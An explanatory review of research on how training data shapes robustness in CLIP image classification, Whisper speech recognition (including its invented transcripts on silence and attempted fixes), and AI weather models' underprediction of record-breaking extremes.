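In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. It lost far less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than models trained on ImageNet. Researchers spent the next few years investigating why. CLIP might have learned to recognise objects in conditions absent from its training data, or the data might have included those conditions.

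### Captions as labels

CLIP's labels are the text that accompanied each picture, rather than class names. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) drew up about 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each query. Because nobody had to annotate the pictures, the collection could grow to 400 million pairs, about 300 times the size of the ImageNet training set.

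Captions often don't name the object in a picture. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. A picture of a rocking chair was titled "Silent Rocker", and one of a payphone was titled "A Phone Call at Night". Only 52% of the titles contained the name of the ImageNet class, or 94% when tags and descriptions were included. These figures are probably higher than they would be for captions in general, because ImageNet's makers had found the photographs by searching for the class names. In a broader set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures, only 11% of the captions named exactly one ImageNet class.

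OpenAI's researchers first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. It learned slowly, since many different captions could suit the same picture. They switched to an easier task, which is to work out which caption in a batch belongs to which image. CLIP consists of two networks that train together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Write uᵢ for the list from image i and vⱼ for the list from caption j, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity, uᵢ · vⱼ, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In a batch of N pairs, the loss for image i is

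−log [ exp(k uᵢ·vᵢ) / ( exp(k uᵢ·v₁) + … + exp(k uᵢ·v_N) ) ]

where k is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. This is the usual loss for choosing among categories, except that the categories are the N captions in the batch and the label is the image's own caption. A matching term treats the images as the possible answers for each caption, and training reduces the average of the two. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so a model that gave every caption the same probability would have a loss of 10.4. To do better, the encoders must pick up whatever links a picture to its own caption and no other, which may be the object but may also be the place, the activity or the style of the picture.

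The trained model can sort images into classes that nobody chose in advance. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a cow" and "A photo of a camel", and CLIP returns the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples from the new task. If the similarities are 0.30 for the cow caption and 0.25 for the camel caption, and k is 100, the largest value the training allowed, CLIP gives "cow" a probability of 99.3%. A class name alone can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the machine or the bird), and putting the names into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over 80 such sentences raised it by another 3.5 points.

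The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images. However, CLIP's developers checked scores on full validation sets throughout the project, so ImageNet was not entirely new to them.

### A gap up to 75% smaller

Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on seven sets of shifted images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches, and renditions such as paintings and sculptures. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these as on the ordinary test. CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. For a model with 76% accuracy on the ordinary test and 44% on shifted images, a 75% reduction would raise the shifted accuracy to 68%.

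Much of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to CLIP using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Only ImageNetV2, which was collected using ImageNet's method, showed a clear gain. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on renditions and by 3.8 on ObjectNet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports a similar pattern over a wider range of datasets, with fine-tuning on ImageNet hurting performance more on datasets less like ImageNet.

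CLIP also did poorly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It scored 88%, which is worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". They described it as a way around the problem that assumes a large and varied enough collection will leave nothing outside the training distribution, and they called that assumption naive.

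### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its robustness had several possible causes. Fang and colleagues listed five: the number of training images, their distribution, the training captions, the written class names used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs. They set aside the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that it does not change effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary test data predicts.

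To isolate the effect of the captions, they trained models on the ImageNet photographs whose Flickr text they had recovered. Some models learned from images and text, as in CLIP, and others were ordinary classifiers trained on the same images with class labels. Both kinds fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

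Since captions were not enough to produce effective robustness, the researchers tested whether they were necessary. They used the 14.8 million Flickr pictures, a collection on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that learns to match two altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on 1.7 million of the pictures, which they labeled with a plain text search for class names in the captions. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

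Prompt wording and contrastive training did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings of the class names, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if random guesses were mixed into the predictions. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training images. If it is right, captions help indirectly, by letting developers use a much wider range of images than annotators could label.

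But "a wider range" is vague and can mislead. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned pictures, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and found that no source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six sources gave the same relation between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy.

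When models were trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pictures from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from across the web, their line lay between the lines for 15 million pictures from each source alone. It still lay between them when all 30 million pictures were used, and varying the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. For a given shift, adding a second source can therefore lower effective robustness below what the more useful source provides alone, although it may still raise accuracy.

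### Removing near-duplicates

If the images were responsible for CLIP's performance, the reason might be that its collection of 400 million web images contained the test images themselves, or others very like them. Radford and colleagues checked for overlap with 35 test sets and found a median of 2.2%, with almost no effect on overall scores, but they did not retrain CLIP without the overlapping images.

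In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined how much CLIP's performance depends on test images resembling its training images. They had some reason to expect a large effect. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet objects, had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

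The researchers used CLIP's image encoder to measure how similar two pictures were. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then searched a 200-million-image version of LAION and deleted every picture that was more similar to the test image than that one. The pruned collection was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet was. For ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted 8.3 million pictures.

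Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would have scored about 14% on the sketches. The equivalent pruning lowered accuracy on a set of renditions by 3.4 points and made almost no difference on the other four tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-duplicates could not explain most of CLIP's robustness, and that CLIP learned more general features from the scale and variety of its data.

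The researchers acknowledged a large gap in their method. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of cats, chairs and aeroplanes, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like. They had not tried to remove all sketches because they doubted that anyone could define the category cleanly. It was unclear, for example, whether it should include tattoos, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

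### Training without drawings and paintings

The following year, some of the same researchers found a workable definition, based mainly on texture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) counted a picture as natural if it kept fine surface detail, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. It classed pictures with elements of both, or of neither, as ambiguous.

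One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images in this way. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds high enough that 98% of the images accepted in a validation set belonged to the right group. As a result, the classifier for natural images recognised only 41% of natural images, and nearly two thirds of LAION ended up in the ambiguous group. The rest formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

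The same classifiers identified at least 6.4% of the pictures left in the most heavily pruned collection of 2023, more than 11 million, as renditions. This is domain contamination, since the earlier pruning had removed the near-copies of test pictures but left many other renditions.

The test sets also needed cleaning, since some supposed renditions were photographs. Among 1,000 images from a standard set of paintings, the researchers counted 101 photographs. They removed such images from the tests and trained CLIP models from scratch on different collections of 57 million pictures each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

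| Training set | Renditions in it | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Very few | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | About 4.5 to 8 million | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 13 million | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 16 million | 38.6% | 42.1% |

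Without renditions in its training data, CLIP was slightly better on photographs but less than half as accurate on renditions. Any renditions the classifiers missed would have helped the natural-only model, so the true effect may be larger. From 4 million to 57 million training images, the natural-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random samples.

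The effective robustness of the natural-only models on renditions also dropped towards that of models trained on ImageNet. But on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, it matched that of CLIP models trained on the full mixture, so web photographs alone were enough for robustness to new photographs. It is unknown whether this robustness comes from better general features or from web photographs that already show objects at odd angles and in odd places. Finding out would require a classifier for unusual viewpoints, which is harder to build than one for drawings.

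### How far the result extends

All the CLIP models in the experiment used the same architecture, a fairly small vision transformer. They were trained on at most 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used in 2021 and about a hundredth of the largest collections since. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because it barely changed over a fourteenfold range, and for other architectures because earlier studies found that architecture has little influence on effective robustness. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are extrapolations. The study also compared only one pair of domains, and a shift from photographs to X-rays, or from one country's streets to another's, might give different results.

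Two features of the design could have exaggerated the effect. The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each collection, so removing renditions may also have removed most pictures of some objects. This is unlikely to explain much, because accuracy on photographs did not suffer. The researchers also left ambiguous pictures out of LAION-Natural but kept them in the random sample. Some of these pictures, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane, might be particularly useful for linking drawings to real objects, and the model trained on LAION-Natural saw few of them.

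### Mixing photographs and renditions

The two clean collections also let the researchers vary the mixture, first by changing the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. According to the main text of the paper, the best average over photographs and renditions came from a mixture with between one and three photographs for every rendition. The ratio is reversed in the caption to the corresponding chart. The best range was the same for every dataset size they tried.

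They then kept the number of photographs fixed and added renditions. The more photographs a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. Apparently, models learn much of what objects look like from photographs and need only a modest number of renditions to connect that knowledge to the new style. The table also supports this, since the random sample, with at most 8 million renditions by the researchers' estimate, scored only about a point lower on renditions than the mixture with 13 million. However, adding a few renditions improved rendition accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions only slightly improved accuracy on photographs.

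Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, studied whether CLIP can recognise an object in a style it has seen only for other objects. For example, a model might have to recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats. They trained CLIP models on smaller collections, of about half a million to 10 million images, and controlled which objects appeared in which styles. Every model saw photographs of all the objects. They tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of objects, and each model chose from a longer list of possible answers.

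| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

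Training on a variety of styles raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, even when the test style was not among them. Accuracy was still 14 points lower than for the model trained on sketches of the tested objects. Adding sketches of other objects could even reduce accuracy slightly, probably because the model learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show cats, chairs and cups, the model can learn that a sketch is always one of those, and it will label a sketch of a dog as "cat". When the objects sketched in training were not among the possible answers, the model could not make this mistake, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

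Kempf and colleagues think this explains why CLIP performed so well in 2023 when trained without near-duplicates. The pruned collection still contained photographs of the tested objects and sketches of many other things, and CLIP could combine the two. Models can't always do this, and with a set of very simple doodles, one model correctly classified 51% of the objects it had seen as doodles but under 2% of those it had not. Doodles shared fewer neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with each other, as if the model had learned to process doodles separately.

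The study also found that both CLIP and ordinary classifiers became more robust as the mixture of styles widened, but CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's rich captions may explain the difference, citing two 2024 studies that found such an effect. The choice of pictures still looks like the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but captions may contribute more than Fang and colleagues found.

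### Illusion or practical solution

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude from their experiment that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation beyond the training domain. This is largely right as a criticism of the tests. ImageNet-Sketch measures how a model handles an unseen style only if the model was trained without sketches. A high score from a model trained on millions of them is little evidence of how it will handle the next unfamiliar style, as CLIP's failure on MNIST had already suggested.

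"Illusion" is too strong a word for the models. The natural-only model's 17.8% on renditions is far above chance, which is below 1% on tests with hundreds of classes. CLIP can also recognise some objects in a style in which it has never seen them, as the experiments with sketches show. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) examines combinations of concepts that occur in real test images but never together in the training data. It reports that CLIP's success with these combinations can be predicted from how often the separate concepts occur in the training data. The extra accuracy is also real, whatever its source, for someone searching a museum's drawings.

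Broad coverage is therefore practical when developers can foresee the conditions of use and find examples of them. A few million renditions among 57 million pictures more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Broad coverage works less well for rare things. Udandarao et al. (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that each equal gain in CLIP's accuracy on a concept requires multiplying the number of training examples by the same factor. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, gaining another ten requires 10,000 examples. The web can supply that many pictures of a common animal, but ten times as many pictures of a rare object may not exist.

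## Whisper: speech recognition when there is no speech

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Some of CLIP's developers worked on it and again used online text as labels, this time the transcripts and subtitles of recordings. Whisper makes far fewer errors in unfamiliar conditions than models trained on one clean dataset. But when a recording contains only silence, noise or music, it often writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Silence and music are common in online recordings, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the labels seem to be part of the cause.

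### From sound to text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe a training set of 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. About 117,000 hours are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair foreign speech with English translations. The researchers used automatic filters to remove bad transcripts, such as those entirely in capitals, which looked like the output of older speech recognisers. They also trained a first model, inspected the large sources on which it made the most errors, and found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

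Whisper's developers cut the recordings into 30-second segments and labelled each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. For segments without speech, the intended label was a special "no speech" marker.

Whisper handles a segment in three steps:

1. A program measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which turns the segment into a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers.
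2. An encoder network converts the grid into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds.
3. A decoder network writes the output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It starts with markers for the language and the task (transcription or translation), continues with the words, and finishes with an end marker.

At each step, the decoder gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the audio x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole transcript y₁, …, yₘ is therefore

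P(y₁, …, yₘ given x) = P(y₁ given x) × P(y₂ given x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ given x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

and the training loss is the negative logarithm of this product. The earlier words are useful because sound alone cannot distinguish "their" from "there". But they also make the decoder a language model, which can continue a sentence with little help from the audio. After "Thank you for", the word "watching" is fairly likely whatever the microphone picked up.

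### Fewer errors on unfamiliar speech

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model, that learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both had the same error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings.

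| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Common Voice (sentences read by volunteers) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphone) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 tests other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

This is effective robustness in the sense used for photo classifiers, since two models with equal scores on the reference test differ widely on other data. Whisper was also more accurate in heavy pub noise, although many of the models trained on LibriSpeech were more accurate when there was little noise.

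Adding training data helped Whisper most in languages for which it had little. Increasing the training set from 54,000 to 681,000 hours lowered the average English error rate only from 10.9% to 9.9%, but lowered the multilingual rate from 36.4% to 29.2%. Across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in the amount of training data in the language.

None of these scores measures what Whisper does when nobody speaks. Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a silent recording.

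### How often Whisper invents text

Radford and colleagues listed "complete hallucination", a transcript unrelated to the audio, among Whisper's faults. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi et al., 2024) measured how often Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to transcripts of interviews. The study used 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds, of people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and of a control group. The researchers ran each recording through OpenAI's transcription service in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text often changed between runs while correct text stayed the same, so they checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said.

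"Careless Whisper" confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested. Whisper transcribed each recording twice, and 312 of the transcripts contained invented text. Of these, 38% included something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a false sign of authority like a web address. When one speaker broke off while retelling Cinderella, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The true rate is probably higher, because comparing the two runs misses text that Whisper invented identically both times.

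Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of the control group. Pauses may explain some of the difference. Whisper was more likely to invent text when a larger share of the recording contained no voice, and that share averaged 41% for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group.

By December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still caused it to invent text. Five competing companies' services invented nothing on the same recordings, so Koenecke and colleagues believed that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and other systems may fail on different ones. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of a set of noise recordings.

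Whisper produces made-up text much more often when the audio contains no speech. In 2025, Mateusz Barański and co-workers found that large-v3, a later version of Whisper, produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs (cited in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*). Other published figures for the same model range from about 20% to 100%.

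Much of this range arises because researchers count different things. Whisper's standard software has a filter that discards a segment's text if the no-speech marker has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability below 0.37). Three studies ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) counted clips whose text passed the two-part filter. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted text that remained after a filter based on the no-speech probability alone.

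| What counted as invented text | Rate on UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|
| Any output | 99.97% |
| Clips that pass the two-part filter | 95.98% |
| Text left after the no-speech filter alone | 76.08% |

The rate also depends on the sounds used. Under the last of these rules, the rate for large-v3 was 76% on UrbanSound8K, 44% on ESC-50 (a set of environmental sounds), and 21% on non-speech clips from a third collection. Barański and co-workers found that the length of the recording also changed the rate.

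The problem can be almost invisible in ordinary speech collections. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) searched several collections for signs of invented text, such as words where a speech detector found no voice. The search flagged 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which come from YouTube and often have loud backgrounds, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but its makers kept only the parts of the recordings with speech.

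### Subtitles as labels

Aparin and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Since nobody checked most of the transcripts by hand, segments of silence, noise or music may have come with arbitrary text, and the model learned to link them with fluent sentences. Subtitle files are often inaccurate as transcripts because they contain text that nobody speaks, such as a translator's credit or a message thanking viewers.

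Whisper's invented text supports this explanation. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy (2025) relays users' reports that Whisper transcribes complete silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic, and as a credit to the broadcaster ZDF for the subtitles in German. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations, one of which ended with a subtitle credit. Radford and colleagues had found a similar fault during development. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names because many training transcripts included them, although the audio rarely revealed them. A short round of fine-tuning on transcripts without names fixed this.

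A simplified example suggests how a few wrong labels can have such a large effect. Suppose the training set has 1,000 silent segments, of which 900 are labeled with the no-speech marker and 100 with the words "Thanks for watching". A model that fits these labels perfectly gives the marker a probability of 0.9 on silence. However, Whisper's software uses this probability only as a score for the filter, and the decoder produces text anyway. All the silent segments labeled with text had the same phrase, so the decoder gives each of its words a probability close to 1. Their average log-probability is then close to 0, and the filter keeps the phrase despite the 0.9. Training on ten times as many recordings from the same sources would not change either number.

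In practice, Aparin and colleagues found that the no-speech probability is often low as well, so the filter fails on both counts.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because OpenAI released Whisper's weights but not its training data, and outsiders cannot count the mislabelled segments. Subtitle credits also cannot explain all of the outputs. Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 wrote just "so" for 55% of the UrbanSound8K clips. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that it transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog", so the audio still had some influence. The decoder's reliance on earlier words probably contributes. Conformer-CTC, a recogniser without such a decoder, wrote text for only 13.5% of the UrbanSound8K clips, but it was also trained on different data, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

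Whisper's tendency to invent text when there is no speech may spread to other models, because developers often use its transcripts as labels for new recognisers. They filter out invented text first, which makes the labels cleaner, but Zolkepli argues that this also removes the examples that could teach the new model to write nothing.

### Speech detectors and other filters

The simplest remedy is to run a speech detector first and give Whisper only the parts with a voice. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the detector in WhisperX, a widely used add-on. Across their three sets of non-speech sounds, it lowered the average rate of invented text from 47% to 5%, and it rejected no speech from LibriSpeech. LibriSpeech is a weak test of this, however, because audiobook readers are easier to detect than a faint voice in a noisy room. Detectors also let some noise through. Silero, a popular detector,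 correctly classifies only 61% of ESC-50 clips, according to Wang and colleagues.

Deleting well-known invented phrases from the finished transcripts lowered the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%. It can also delete a "thank you" that someone actually said.

Making Whisper's own filter stricter reduces invented text but also rejects more speech. With the medium-sized Whisper model, lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 43% to 13%, but raised the share of LibriSpeech recordings wrongly rejected from 0.09% to 0.80%.

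### Fine-tuning three attention heads

Wang and colleagues changed the model itself. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, components that combine information from the tokens written so far. The researchers switched off one head at a time, in every layer, and measured the effect on UrbanSound8K. Switching off the three most influential heads together reduced the share of clips with invented text from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings from 2.1% to 3.6%.

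They then switched the three heads back on and fine-tuned only those heads on 105 hours of noise and music, where every label was an empty transcript. Whisper now produced text for 15.5% of the clips, and its word error rate was 2.2%. Fine-tuning the whole decoder on the same kind of data almost eliminated invented text but raised the word error rate to 100%.

The figure of 15.5% may be somewhat flattering, because the researchers used UrbanSound8K both to choose the heads and to test the result.

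### Why training on silence makes a model miss speech

When every training label is an empty transcript, a model can fit the data perfectly either by writing nothing when there is no speech or by always writing nothing. These two rules differ only on speech, which this training data does not contain, so the loss cannot favour the first. Similarly, the cow and camel pictures could be classified by either shape or background. Fine-tuning only three heads limits the damage to speech transcription because the rest of the network stays the same.

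To remedy this, Zolkepli added recordings that actually contain the phrases Whisper tends to invent. He collected 40,891 such phrases from public lists, selected those seen at least twice, and used speech synthesisers to produce them in 83 languages. A model trained on both kinds of recording has to use the audio to decide whether to write "thank you for watching".

He fine-tuned large-v3 under 33 settings, each with and without these synthetic phrases. Both versions of the training data also included some ordinary speech. Empty transcripts made up 77% of the labels without the phrases and 47% with them. The table shows the original model, a setting with close to the median effect, and the setting that produced the model Zolkepli considers best. The first column of results covers 4,421 real recordings in which a detector found no voice, and the second covers synthetic phrases kept out of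 training.

| Model | Wrote words without speech | Recovered spoken phrases | Word error rate, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Typical setting, no phrases | 93.7% | 58.8% | 3.4% |
| Typical setting, with phrases | 80.1% | 76.7% | 3.4% |
| Best model's setting, no phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Best model's setting, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

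Adding the phrases reduced invented text in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model is in one of the two exceptions for invented text: its counterpart trained without phrases invented less text but missed almost half of the spoken phrases. The model that invented the least text, also trained without phrases, wrote words for only 7.1% of the voiceless recordings and recovered 29.2% of the phrases.

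On silence, the best model reduced the rate from 61.9% to 2.4%, but the test had only 42 clips, so this is a change from 26 clips to one. The result on real recordings is more reliable but less impressive, because the model still wrote words for nearly half of them. Some of the gain on spoken phrases may be specific to synthetic voices, because the same speech synthesisers produced the training and test phrases.

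Testing on LibriSpeech did not reveal the missed phrases. The best model's setting gave a word error rate of 4.1% both with and without the phrases, although one version recovered far more short phrases than the other. Wang and colleagues tested real speech only on LibriSpeech, so their model might have a similar weakness.

English tests can also miss damage to performance in other languages. Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate of invented text on UrbanSound8K to 19.9% by adjusting large-v3's internal signals without changing its weights. The adjustment raised the word error rate on clean English recordings from LibriSpeech from 2.1% to 3.7%, but it raised the character error rate on one Chinese test from 9% to 60%. Zolkepli's best model did better, but its average character error rate over 58 languages still rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. He trained each model for only 1,000 steps and does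 not yet know whether longer training would reverse the increase.

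## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

AI weather models have much cleaner labels than the subtitles that Whisper learned from. Their input is the state of the atmosphere at one time, and the label is its state a few hours later. On most days they now forecast better than the physics-based programs that weather services have relied on for over half a century. It is less clear how they behave when the weather is hotter, colder or windier than anything in the training data for that place. Such record heat is becoming more common as the climate warms.

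### Learning from reconstructed weather

Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in the record, which ECMWF filled by combining observations with a physics-based model. ERA5's grid cells are a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 km at the equator.

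Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the states x at two times six hours apart and predicts the next one:

predicted x(t + 6 h) = f( x(t), x(t − 6 h); θ )

The program then feeds the prediction back in as input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather works similarly but has separate networks for steps of different lengths. Training typically minimises the squared or absolute difference between predicted and reconstructed values, averaged over the globe.

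Physics-based models instead calculate the next state from equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The best known is HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. It approximates processes too small for its grid and has systematic errors of its own, but it uses the same equations when the temperature passes a historical record.

The AI model GraphCast outperformed the physics-based model HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers. AI models need far less computing power to run, but *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that they still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting conditions.

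### A benchmark of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi, on weather beyond their training range. For each grid cell s and calendar month m, they defined the heat record as

r(s, m) = the highest temperature at s in month m from 1979 to 2017

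and counted every later temperature above r(s, m) as record-breaking. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. These are not separate weather events, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for days.

Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), although Pangu-Weather did not beat HRES on temperature. But HRES had the smallest errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar. The 2020 GraphCast forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2019, which should if anything have made the test easier for GraphCast.

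The AI models' forecasts were not extreme enough, and their average error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an implicit "(soft) cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. A forecast capped at a record of 40°C would be at least 1 degree too low on a 41°C day and at least 3 degrees too low on a 43°C day. HRES had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records, and its error on cold records was nearly constant. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to make mistakes on the same events.

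### The forecaster's dilemma

If a test counts only record-breaking days, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will look excellent. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Choosing test cases by their outcome rewards exaggeration and penalises forecasts that honestly give the average of the possible outcomes.

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose today's information implies that a later temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 38°C. If the same situation arose many times, the results would be as follows.

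| Cases counted | Share of all cases | Average temperature | Average error of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above the record | 15.9% | 41.1°C | −3.1 |
| At least 2 degrees above it | 2.3% | 42.7°C | −4.7 |
| At least 4 degrees above it | 0.1% | 44.6°C | −6.6 |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin, even though this forecast is ideal and has no cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, in general, an ideal mean forecast falls short on outcomes selected for being extreme, and that raising the threshold can only increase the shortfall. The linear growth of the error in the benchmark therefore does not by itself establish a cap.

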